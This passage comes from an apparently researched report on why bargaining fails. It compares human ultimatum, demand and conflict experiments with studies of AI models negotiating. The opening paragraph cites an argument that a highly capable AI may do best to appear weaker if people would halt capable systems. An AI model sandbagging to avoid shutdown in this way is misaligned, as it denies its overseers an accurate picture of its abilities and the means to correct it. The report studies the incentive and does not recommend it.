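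Only part of this carries over to two AI systems facing each other. Two systems of similar design would have more in common and might agree on limits more easily. But their abilities would still be hard to measure and could still change quickly. One system may also have a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then under certain conditions every highly capable AI does best to appear weaker, whether or not it shares human goals. A rival that planned to attack before the other system grew too strong could create the same incentive.

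Making a commitment credible is similarly difficult. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking this promise would have to outweigh the gain even after AI had made the country far stronger, and today's penalties might seem trivial by then. The country's aims might also change, so a sincere promise now is not enough. Changing aims are a particular concern with AI systems, because even a minor update can change how a model behaves. A rival could infer little about the next version from a promise made by the current one unless something also bound the developer.

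Clifton's remaining two causes, a taste for conflict and miscoordination, do not go away as systems get better at inspection and commitment. An AI might acquire a taste for conflict in training, for example if developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, since hurting an opponent then works as well as doing better oneself. Such a taste would narrow the bargaining range. If B enjoyed A's losses enough to reduce B's own loss from fighting from 15 to 5, the range in the first example would shrink from 25 to 15. Miscoordination matters most for the demand game.

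### Is a clash of demands a cause of war?

A plain demand game leaves out most of the causes on these lists:

| Cause | How it leads to a fight | In a plain demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A side misjudges the other's strength or costs | Absent: both know the payoffs |
| Commitment problem | A side expects the other to break the deal | Absent: the experimenter pays out at once |
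| Indivisible prize | No division suits both | Absent: players can split the 100 finely |
| Biased representative | The negotiator wants something different from its side | Possible, depending on the instructions |
| Three or more sides | Some coalition can overturn every deal | Absent: there are two players |
| Taste for conflict | A side gains from the other's loss | Possible |
| Clashing demands | Each side expects the other to settle for less | Present: the usual cause of impasse |

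Fearon's model supports the view that laboratory experiments leave out the causes of war. In the first example, if both sides know everything, A demands 75, the most B will accept, and they never fight. The model therefore predicts no war under conditions in which demand games still produce impasses. It attributes the risk of war to secrets and broken promises, which a plain demand game rules out.

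But this result depends on only one side making an offer. In Fearon's model, A names its demand and B sees it before choosing between peace and war, so their demands can never clash. Suppose instead that both sides name their shares of 100 at the same time and fight if the total exceeds 100. If A asks for 70 and B asks for 35, they fight and can expect only 50 and 25. B would rather have accepted the remaining 30, and A the remaining 65, so either demand would have succeeded if the other side had waited to hear it. They fight even though each knows the other's strength and costs, and both would have kept any deal.

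Clifton includes miscoordination for this reason. Fearon assumes that the sides will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one, whereas Clifton assumes only that each side does what looks best given its beliefs about the other. Jackson and Morelli mention miscoordination only in a footnote about sides that commit to a minimum share at the same time.

Fearon considered one kind of coordination failure, in which each side attacks only because it expects the other to. He thought it farfetched that two states would fail to solve this by talking if it were their only problem. That is a fair objection to Goldstein's argument about limited war, where both sides want the same outcome. The objection is weaker when demands clash, because a side that wants 70 and a side that wants 35 want different outcomes, and each has a reason to use the talks to insist on its own demand.

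A better objection is that real disputes rarely end with the first pair of demands. If the demands add up to 105, either side can ask for less before fighting starts. Clashing demands should therefore cause a war only if the sides cannot back down in time or have made commitments they cannot withdraw.

AI systems may be unusually good at making such commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people who let AI assistants schedule a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody gets anything. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Suppose each person expects the other to send a program that gives way only to a program that never gives way itself.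 The best reply is to send a program that insists on its owner's preferred slot regardless of what it reads. Both people do so, so the assistants choose different slots and the meeting never takes place.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a fallback to the programs. In the scheduling example, if the programs' first choices clash and both contain the same fallback, they switch to the third slot. Given some assumptions about what the players believe, each player is willing to accept a fallback that gives it at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each player 1 instead of 0. But in a demand game the guarantee is zero, the same as the usual payoff from impasse, because one efficient way to split 100 is to give a player nothing.

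Two sides may fail to agree even on a deal that would bind them both in advance. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) discusses this problem using a game of chicken. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 3 and rule out a crash. But if each driver is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss.

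Their solution is for the drivers to commit to a substitute game in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5. Each driver loses 2 in a crash instead of 9, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1. This is possible in their example because one driver has a further option, conceding outright, that produces a larger total for the two to share through payments. The incentives keep the same pattern, so the drivers should play as they would have in the original game, and neither has to admit that it might have lost. They would crash just as often but lose less each time, so an impasse rate would not register the improvement. The method relies on players treating the two games alike, which is uncertain for current language models, given how much the wording of a prompt can affect their play.

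Stronger commitments make promises easier to believe, but they could also cause conflict by letting each side lock in a demand before it knows the other's. Clifton warns that more credible threats could increase the total losses from conflict. If AI systems do learn to inspect each other and bind themselves, their remaining disputes will look more like demand games. A dispute between two of today's air-defence systems would look much less like one, because their strengths are hidden and no one can enforce a deal.

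Because the causes differ, the direction of an effect found in the laboratory also may not carry over to high-stakes conflict. Messages should help players make compatible demands, but in Fearon's model with hidden costs they leave the risk of war unchanged. Messages could therefore reduce impasses in a demand-game experiment without making conflict less likely in a standoff over hidden strength.

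The size of demands is a more promising link. In both settings, asking for more raises the chance of failure, either because the two sides' demands become incompatible or because the other side is more willing to fight than expected. A model that habitually asks for 60 in the laboratory might also make risky demands in a standoff, unless it becomes more cautious when it has more to lose.

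## Does raising the stakes make bargaining fail less often?

Negotiators might take fewer risks when they have more to lose. If AI systems behave this way, impasse rates from games over points or a few dollars will overstate how often those systems fail to agree when cargo or lives are at risk. In some experiments, people turn down fewer offers when the sums are very large. The evidence on AI models is much weaker, partly because the models tested had nothing to gain or lose.

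### When a bigger prize should make no difference

Suppose a player is sure to get 50 if it asks for 50. If it asks for 60, it gets 60 when the other side gives way and nothing when the other side refuses. Call the probability that the other side gives way p. Asking for 60 is better on average only if:

60p > 50, so p > 5/6, or about 83%

Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 turns the condition into 60,000p > 50,000, and the threshold is still 5/6. A player who values every extra dollar equally should therefore make the same choice over $100 as over $100,000. Likewise, the two players who each asked for 60 one time in three and failed to agree in one encounter in nine would fail just as often if the prize were 1,000 times larger.

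Now suppose that an impasse also costs the player 100, as it might if spoiled cargo or a damaged port followed. The threshold rises:

60p − 100(1 − p) > 50, so p > 15/16, or about 94%

In both cases, a player that pushes for 60 gets 10 more than the safe choice would give it if the other side gives way. If the other side doesn't, the player ends up 50 worse off than with the safe choice in the first case and 150 worse off in the second. The player should therefore push only if the odds that the other side gives way are better than 5 to 1 in the first case and 15 to 1 in the second. This may be why most models in Affonso's study usually swerved in the game of chicken, where a crash is far worse than giving way.

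"Raising the stakes" can therefore mean a bigger prize or a more damaging failure, and these can have opposite effects. In the example based on Fearon's model, two sides disputed a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost them 10 and 15. If the prize grows to 1,000 and the costs of fighting stay the same, the bargaining range is still 25 wide but shrinks from 25% of the prize to 2.5%. With the original prize, a deal was impossible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 1.25. That threshold falls to 1.025 with the larger prize, so a small misjudgement could start a war. If the costs of fighting grow as fast as the prize, the range stays at 25% of the prize and a deal is as easy to reach as before. If they grow faster, the range becomes a larger share of the prize and peace gets easier.

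People do not value every dollar equally, but ordinary risk aversion alone does not make the size of the prize matter. A player whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its winnings, for example, asks for 60 only if the chance of success is above √(50/60), or about 91%. That threshold is higher than the 83% for a player who values every dollar equally, but it is also the same at every scale. Larger sums make a player more careful only if its risk aversion grows with the amount at stake. Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* cites lottery experiments in India in which people did behave this way.

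People also care about fairness, but acting on it costs more as the prize grows. Someone who rejects 10% as unfair gives up $1 when the prize is $10 and $1 million when it is $10 million. The survey *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) describes several theories in which people reject unfair offers less often as rejection costs them more. In one, by the economist Matthew Rabin, the satisfaction from responding to unfairness has an upper limit and the satisfaction from money has none, so people accept unfair offers once the sums are large enough.

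When the stakes are high, the person making the offer may offer the other side a bigger share for fear of losing the prize, or a smaller one because the other side will be reluctant to refuse a large sum. Karagözoğlu and Urhan think these opposing effects may be one reason experiments on stakes have given such mixed results. Some researchers found an effect when they changed the prize by a few dollars, and others found none when they raised it from $200 to $20,000.

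### What people do when the sums are large

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. In practice, proposers usually offer around 40% of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

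The impasse rate in this game is the share of offers that responders reject. Responders know the offer before they answer, so every impasse is a deliberate refusal, unlike in the demand game, where the two sides can fail to agree by accident.

Researchers can afford to offer stakes that are high relative to income where wages are low. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in villages in north-east India with stakes of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. The largest was worth about a year's income. Because people seldom make very low offers, the instructions encouraged low offers by pointing out that a responder who wanted only money should accept any offer.

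Andersen and colleagues found that responders were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the prize was large. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that responders rejected one of the 24 offers (4%) at the highest stakes. But they still rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the prize was about a month's income.

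With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the top could be as high as 18%, since that rate would still produce one rejection or none about 5% of the time. A rate as high as 25% is unlikely, because it would produce so few rejections less than 1% of the time.

Cameron ran a similar experiment with university students in Indonesia in 1994. Everyone played once for 5,000 rupiah, which bought about as much as $10 to $15 in the United States. They then played again, with a new partner, for the same amount or for much more. The largest prize was about three times what the students spent in an average month. One group played both rounds for imaginary money. The second round went as follows:

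| Prize in the second round | Pairs | Average offer | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 29 | 40% | 31% |
| 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 45% | 9% |
| 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 42% | 10% |
| 200,000 rupiah, imaginary | 40 | 40% | 45% |

With real money, failures fell by about two-thirds when the prize rose from 5,000 to 40,000 rupiah, but raising it to 200,000 brought no further fall. Failures fell partly because proposers made fewer low offers. In the group that went on to play for 200,000 rupiah, the number who offered less than 20% fell from nine to three. When Cameron compared offers of the same percentage, responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept at 200,000 rupiah than at 5,000. The samples were too small for this to be firm evidence. The difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, and a joint test of all three prizes found no significant difference.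 Even at the highest stakes, one student rejected an offer worth roughly what he spent in a month.

In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) collected more data per person by having Slovak participants play the ultimatum game ten times, each time with a different partner. Some played for 60 crowns a game, worth 2.5 hours of average wages, and others for 300 or 1,500 crowns, the latter worth 62.5 hours. The rejection rate was 17.1% at the lowest stakes, 12.1% in the middle and 8.8% at the highest, so raising the stakes 25-fold roughly halved it.

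Slonim and Roth saw no such pattern in the first of the ten games. Responders rejected 3 of the 14 offers below half at the lowest stakes and 4 of the 15 at the highest. This could explain why several earlier experiments, in which people played only once or twice, found no effect.

Larger stakes may also make people's behaviour less varied. In the second round of Cameron's experiment, the standard deviation of offers was 18 percentage points for the smallest prize and 10 to 12 for the larger ones. If demands in a demand game also varied less, and settled on shares that added up to no more than the prize, bargaining would fail less often. This is a guess, because only one side makes a proposal in Cameron's game.

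### Bolder offers can cancel the benefit

When responders become more willing to accept, proposers have a reason to offer less, and the proposers in India did offer less. Their average offer fell from 24% of the smallest prize to 17% and 14% of the next two and 12% of the largest, according to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* by Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), who later gave the same task to AI models. The average offer at the largest prize was still worth 500 times as much as the average offer at the smallest, which helps to explain why almost nobody turned it down. In Slovakia, proposers who played for the larger prizes offered less as they gained experience.

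Smaller offers could in principle make failure more common. Suppose that a proposer can offer either 40 or 20 out of 100, and that responders are half as likely to reject each offer when the stakes are high:

| Offer | Rejected at low stakes | Proposer's average | Rejected at high stakes | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 54 | 5% | 57 |
| 20 | 40% | 48 | 20% | 64 |

At low stakes, a proposer who wants the most money offers 40% of the prize, and 10% of encounters end in impasse. At high stakes, the same proposer earns more by offering 20% of the prize, and 20% of encounters end in impasse. The failure rate doubles even though responders are more willing to accept low offers and the proposer makes no mistake.

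When the stakes were raised in Slovakia, the total failure rate fell despite smaller offers, and in Indonesia offers did not shrink. Larger stakes don't usually lead to smaller offers in the ultimatum game. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 13 comparisons between ultimatum games with smaller and larger prizes. The average difference in offers was about 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

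Larney and colleagues also looked at the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. People gave away a slightly smaller share when the prize was larger (about 0.14 standard deviations). This fits the idea that fear of refusal keeps offers higher in the ultimatum game, but the effect of stakes did not differ significantly between the two games.

Larney and colleagues analysed offers but not how responders reacted to them, so they could not tell whether bargaining failed less often at higher stakes. Many of the experiments were small, and the typical "high" stake in the ultimatum games was only $100. The fall in offers in India may be an exception because the stakes were so high, or because the instructions argued for low offers. An owner who assures an AI negotiator that the other side is bound to back down would be encouraging low offers in much the same way.

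A dispute in which both sides make demands could also turn out worse than these experiments suggest. In the ultimatum game, only the proposer can exploit the other side's caution. In a demand game with a damaging impasse, each player may expect the other to be cautious and so demand more. If both do this, making failure more damaging will not prevent an impasse.

### AI models and larger numbers

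Polachek and colleagues gave ten AI models the instructions from the Indian experiment and asked each for an offer. They used the original four prizes and added a fifth of 200,000 rupees, with about 300 offers from most models at each level. The average offers of four of the models show how little they had in common:

| Prize in rupees | People in India | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Kimi K1.5 |
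|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 5.9% | 45% | 9% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 17% | 1.3% | 35% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0.3% | 37% | 39% | 19.0% |
| 20,000 | 12% | 0.1% | 37% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | Not tested | 0% | 34% | 10% | 0.3% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the ten whose offers fell at every step, as people's did. But its offers started at 6% and ended at zero, so it didn't behave much like the villagers. The offers of the other nine either rose and fell or stayed about the same.

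Nobody answered these offers, so the experiment has no impasse rate. Estimating one would require getting responses to the offers, and the estimate would depend on whether people or other models answered, and on which ones.

It is also doubtful that the models were weighing the risk of refusal at all. Polachek and colleagues also had them play the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse, and five of the ten, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave away more there than in the ultimatum game. If a model does not make better offers to a player who can refuse, concern about losing the prize is unlikely to explain why its offers change as the prize grows.

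*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the scaling argument directly. Copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, framed as a criminal interrogation, in which each tried to keep its own penalties low. In the basic version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it received 0 and the other received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this should not change the choices of a player that cares only about its penalties.

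All five models changed their behaviour anyway:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | As the penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Fell, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Varied but stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose sharply |

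These results do not support a general claim that models become more or less cooperative when the numbers get bigger. Most of the change came at the small end of the scale, where the penalties were fractions or small whole numbers. Between the basic version and the largest penalties, Han and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the five models. Averaging the models would hide their differences, because some models' changes partly offset others'.

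Even the ranking of the five models depended on the units, although the incentives were the same. Grok cooperated 27% of the time at one scale, less than any other model did at any scale, and 91% of the time at another, more than any other model did at any scale. A test at only one of these scales would have ranked Grok either last or first.

The units also changed the effect of instructions. Han and colleagues told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger scales, Qwen and Grok still did, but Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told they were cooperative.

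Han and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for these effects, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Models may process fractions differently from whole numbers, perhaps because fractional payoffs are rare in their training text. The interrogation story and the line about the player's character stay the same when the penalties change, so they may have relatively more influence when the penalties are tiny. The effects may also come from differences in how companies train their models, or from models learning a distorted version of how people respond to stakes from text.

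All this is indirect evidence about impasse, because players in a prisoner's dilemma don't have to agree on how to divide anything, and in Affonso's data a model's tendency to cooperate did not predict how much it demanded. But since a change of units affects cooperation, it would be rash to assume that it doesn't affect demands.

### Nominal and real stakes

Nominal stakes are the payoffs stated in a prompt or instructions, whether or not anyone receives them. Real stakes are consequences outside the experiment. Cameron's students who played for a real 200,000 rupiah faced both and rejected 10% of offers. Those who played for an imaginary 200,000 rupiah faced only nominal stakes and rejected 45%.

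In the imaginary-money group, raising the prize from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah also did not significantly change how readily responders accepted an offer of a given percentage. A researcher who relied on this group alone would have overestimated the failure rate more than fourfold and missed the effect of stakes on responders.

The experiments with AI models resemble Cameron's imaginary-money session. Polachek and colleagues told the models that all earnings "will be paid to you, in cash, in private", but no model received any cash or could have spent it. They also told the models to respond as if they were human, so the models' offers may reflect what they had read about people. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that people often reject offers below 20%, then went back and forth over whether the user wanted a realistic answer or the one from game theory.

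Other statements in the prompt sometimes changed offers more than the size of the prize did. Telling GPT-4 that it already had 493 rupees lowered its offers by about 15 percentage points, whereas people's earlier earnings had made no clear difference to their offers in India. Repeating the instruction to respond like a human raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 points. By the same estimates, increasing the prize 10,000-fold lowered them by only about 6 points.

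Paying the model would not obviously fix this. When an AI system bargains over berths in a port, the real losses fall on its owner and other people, so the stakes affect its bargaining only if it gives weight to those losses. A person who plays for a month's income already has a reason to care about losing it before the experiment begins. Whether a model cares about its owner's losses depends on its training and instructions, and we may learn very little about that by raising the amounts in an imaginary game.

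Nominal stakes still matter for AI systems at work. A logistics agent gets the value of cargo from a message or a database, much as a model in an experiment gets the size of the prize from a prompt. The scaling experiments are therefore a fair test of how a model responds to such figures, even if they cannot show whether it would act differently when its choices moved real ships. They also point to a mundane risk that agents might bargain differently over the same berth depending on whether a company records its value as 400,000 dollars or 0.4 million.

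## How does the value of walking away or fighting change the rate?

Most laboratory games give both players nothing if they fail to agree. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set the value of walking away at zero for both sides in their haggling tests, although their framework allows other values. In a standoff, the value of walking away or fighting usually differs between the sides. Neither side knows these values exactly, and each can change them beforehand by buying weapons or reserving space at another port. Experiments with people suggest that such differences can greatly affect how often the two sides fail to agree. In one, widening the gap in strength doubled the failure rate when both players made demands, but hardly changed it when they could only accept or reject a proposal.

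### What a fallback does to demands

Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 100. If they fail to agree, the stronger side gets 60 and the weaker side gets 10. An even split, the obvious answer in most demand games, would give the stronger side 10 less than it gets without a deal. Both sides gain only if the stronger one gets more than 60 and less than 90, which is Fearon's bargaining range with different numbers.

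The standard theories of bargaining pick one point in this range. Without a deal the two sides get 70 between them, so agreement adds 30. Each side gets its fallback plus half of the 30, which makes 75 for the stronger side and 25 for the weaker:

Stronger side's share = ½ × (100 + 60 − 10) = 75

A side's share rises by half a point for each point added to its own fallback and falls by the same amount for each point added to the other side's.

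A good fallback also makes it cheaper to push. With nothing to fall back on, a player who could have 50 for certain needed a chance of success above 83% to justify asking for 60. If the same player would get 40 after an impasse, the condition becomes:

60p + 40(1 − p) > 50, so p > 1/2

Better fallbacks can therefore raise the impasse rate even when both players' fallbacks are equal. The two players described earlier each ask for 60 one time in three and for 40 otherwise, so they fail to agree in one encounter in nine. If an impasse gives each of them 20 instead of nothing, asking for 60 becomes more attractive. In the new equilibrium each does it half the time, and the impasse rate more than doubles, to one encounter in four. Each player still takes home 40 on average, because an impasse destroys 60 instead of 100 and they leave less of the prize unclaimed when they agree.

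### The pull of an even split

People do use their fallbacks, but less than the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had students at the University of Aberdeen bargain over £10. Before each bargain, the players spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers. Each finished string added 15p to the player's fallback, the amount they would get if the pair failed to agree. One player in each pair had shorter strings, so the fallbacks were usually unequal. The better-placed player's fallback averaged 43% of the prize, and the other player's averaged 25%. In about a quarter of pairs, one player's fallback was worth more than half the prize, as in the 60 and 10 example.

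Some pairs played the demand game. Others bargained free-form, with two minutes to make and accept offers but no other messages. The demand game ended in impasse 38% of the time and free-form bargaining 20% of the time, so the chance to revise an offer roughly halved the rate. That supports the objection that clashing first demands need not lead to conflict. But a fifth of the free-form pairs still failed to agree, even though both players knew the prize and both fallbacks, and every pair could gain from a deal. They don't seem to have run out of time, since two-thirds of the players in those pairs made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

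Anbarci and Feltovich also measured how strongly demands responded to the two fallbacks, as a share of the response that theory predicts:

| | Demand game | Free-form bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half the prize | 27% | 67% |
| One fallback above half the prize | 70% | 82% |

Only the 82% figure is statistically compatible with a full response. The even split seems to explain much of the shortfall. Even splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in free-form bargaining when they paid both players more than their fallbacks, but 5% and 8% when they paid one player less than their fallback.

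With these average fallbacks, the theory predicts that the better-placed player will ask for 59% of the prize and the other for 41%. In the demand game, they asked for 56% and 48%. The stronger players asked for slightly less than predicted and the weaker players for much more, so the average demands added up to 105% of the prize.

Earning the fallback may have made little difference. In a 2013 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich assigned fallbacks at random, and people responded to them about 40% as much as predicted in the demand game and 60% in free-form bargaining. Social pressure can matter more. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one player would get about 80% of the prize if the pair reached no agreement. Many pairs still split the prize evenly, perhaps because they bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record.

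### When failure leads to a fight

The Aberdeen students collected their fallbacks without a fight, but the sides in a standoff may have to fight for theirs, and what they get depends on how much each spends. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, included this kind of fight in an experiment with 288 people, who played 30 rounds for a prize worth about €11, with partners reshuffled at random.

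If a pair failed to agree, both players bought units of effort. Each player's chance of winning the prize equaled their share of the total effort, and both paid for their effort whether they won or lost. A unit cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5 when the gap in power was small, and 2 and 7 points when it was large. In theory, a fight with the large gap was worth about 60% of the prize to the stronger player and 5% to the weaker, so the stronger player should have preferred fighting to an even split.

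Half of the participants could only accept or reject a proposed split, which gave each player the theoretical value of fighting plus half of what peace would save. The other half played the demand game. They ended up fighting this often:

| | Small gap in power | Large gap in power |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Demand game | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Players fought in every version, although in theory none should have, since both knew everything relevant and some deal was always better for both. Herbst and colleagues take a more modest prediction from a 1979 paper by Wittman, that the balance of power affects who gets what but not how often people fight, because the stronger side asks for more and the weaker side accepts less. This prediction held up for proposed splits but failed badly in the demand game.

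The even split again explains part of the difference. When power was nearly equal, two-thirds of demands were for half the prize, and 46% of pairs divided it equally. When the gap in power was large, fewer than 1% did, and no other division became common. Herbst and colleagues also showed players of the demand game a suggested split that they were free to ignore. With a large gap in power, the rate of fighting went from 53.2% to 51.2%, a difference that could easily be chance, so a suggested number apparently wasn't enough for the players to coordinate on.

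Stronger players also had little reason to settle. With a large gap in power, agreements in the demand game gave them 312 of the 549 points on average, slightly less than the 319 they averaged by fighting. Weaker players averaged 178 from agreements and only 3 from fights, so nearly all the benefit of settling went to them. Fights in the demand game also used up less of the prize when power was unequal, 41% compared with 56% when the players were closely matched.

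Weaker players rejected about a third of the proposed splits, while stronger players rejected about 9%. When the gap in strength was large, a weaker player who refused gave up 122 points for a fight worth about 27 in theory. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some refused because they disliked ending up behind the other player, and only a fight gave them a chance of finishing ahead.

Proposing an even split did not help. When Herbst and colleagues tried it with a small gap in power, 36.8% of pairs fought, because the stronger players now rejected 35% of the proposals. Some people apparently thought that strength should count and others that it shouldn't, so any fixed proposal would meet some objections. In a demand game, players with these views clash only if the stronger one wants more than half and the weaker one insists on half. If the rejection rates reflect how common these views were,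 this combination would occur in about 10% of pairs (0.35 × 0.30). The actual clash rate was 26.9%, so the players must have misjudged each other in other ways too.

Herbst and colleagues also discuss a 2013 experiment by Sieberg and colleagues, in which players took turns making offers over a shrinking prize, and a lottery with known odds decided the outcome if they failed to agree. About a quarter of interactions ended in conflict, and the rate had no clear relationship to the imbalance of power. This agrees with the results for proposed splits. In both experiments, players could respond to a definite offer instead of guessing what the other side would demand.

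Even the direction of an effect may therefore not carry over if the bargaining procedure differs. A forecaster who relied on demand games would expect lopsided standoffs to be more dangerous than balanced ones, while one who relied on proposed splits would expect no difference. Demand games are the better guide if two AI systems commit to their demands before either can see the other's. Experiments with proposed splits are closer to cases where a mediator or one of the systems makes a definite offer.

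### Changing the fallback before bargaining starts

A side can gain from arming even if it never fights, because a better fallback brings a better deal. In the earlier example of a war over a prize of 100, A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting was worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Splitting the benefit of peace equally would give A 62.5. If A spends 5 on weapons that raise its chance of winning to 0.8, fighting becomes worth 70 to A and 5 to B, and A's share of a peaceful deal rises to 82.5.

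If B then spends 5 to restore the old odds, A's share falls back to 62.5, and each side is 5 poorer. The bargaining range has stayed 25 wide, so the two sides might still agree as often as before, and the impasse rate would not reflect the 10 points they spent on weapons.

The incentive to arm depends on how strongly bargainers respond to their fallbacks. If A's share moved by only 27% of the predicted amount, as in the Aberdeen demand games without a dominant player, weapons that cost 5 would gain A only about 5. AI systems that made full use of their fallbacks would have a stronger reason to arm. Herbst and colleagues mention two 2014 experiments in which people chose their own arms, one by Lacomba and colleagues and one by Smith and colleagues.

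An agent can also worsen its own fallback by investing in a relationship. In one test in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI purchasing agent for a film studio decides how much to spend on an installation that works with only one seller's equipment. Spending $30,000 raises the value of a deal from $80,000 to $167,500, a net gain of $57,500. But the studio can't recover the money without a deal, so its fallback drops from zero to a $30,000 loss.

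If the seller then names a final price and takes nearly all of the $167,500, the studio still does better by accepting than by walking away, even though it loses almost $30,000 overall. A buyer that expects this will spend nothing, and both companies will miss out on the improvement. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A logistics agent that adapts its warehouses to one port could face the same problem, and the records would show no impasse.

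### Walking out on a stubborn opponent

An outside option can discourage aggressive demands. In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) had people take turns making offers over a prize that shrank by 10% each round. In some versions, players had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70% of the prize and never accepted less. A person could profit from being mistaken for the robot, because an opponent who believed no better offer would come might give in.

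In half of the main versions, either player could walk out on their turn, and each then got a third of what remained of the prize. A player who demands 70% offers only 30%, so an opponent who takes the demand seriously should leave, and pretending to be a robot then gains nothing.

The results supported this prediction. When some players were robots, 45% of people opened with the robots' demand if nobody could walk out, compared with 13% if they could. The option to walk out also cut the average delay in games between two people from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. In versions without robots, the option did not deter demands above two-thirds, because only about one person in ten made them anyway, but it still shortened the games.

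Efficiency did not improve as expected, because responders walking out reduced it about as much as delays had before. In the version with robots and outside options, 18% of encounters between two people ended with the responder walking out at once. The offers these responders rejected averaged 35% of the prize, slightly more than the third they got by leaving. Heggedal and colleagues attribute such exits to a dislike of unequal deals, since walking out gave both players the same amount.

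An impasse rate would make the outside option look harmful here because it doesn't count waste from slow agreements. The waste came from impasses when players had the option, but nearly all of it came from slow agreements when they didn't, since a game could then end in failure only if the players held out until the prize had shrunk to about 1% of its original value. Impasse rates from two settings are hard to compare unless people can leave equally easily in both.

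### What AI models do with a fallback

The simplest rule about fallbacks is never to accept less than you would get by walking away. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for AI models, states this rule as a condition of rational bargaining. Models can follow it when the comparison is easy. In Ali's games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the voters saw each offer next to their own fallback and vetoed every harmful one.

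Models have done much worse at using a fallback to get a better deal. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had copies of four small OpenAI models haggle over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task had typically settled at $230,000. Shah and colleagues then told the models that one side had a strong alternative and little time pressure, or a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, were as follows when the prompt also described the house and the local market:

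| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less. The only result in the expected direction was that GPT-4.1-mini's strong buyers paid $3,800 less than its weak ones. With o4-mini, weak sellers got $8,700 more than strong ones. These models are small and no longer new, so frontier models may well do better. The prices also do not show how often negotiations failed, and alternatives and time pressure changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

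The driving agents provide one set of AI impasse rates with unequal fallbacks, since each side's fallback depended on how many cars it had. They failed to agree most often when both sides had the same number of cars, the reverse of the pattern among people in Herbst and colleagues' demand game. But the number of cars also changed the arguments each agent could make. Neither Ali nor Shah and colleagues had an impasse lead to a fight that reduced the models' payoffs, or let the models arm beforehand, so their results don't show how a gap in power would affect how often AI systems fail to agree in a standoff.

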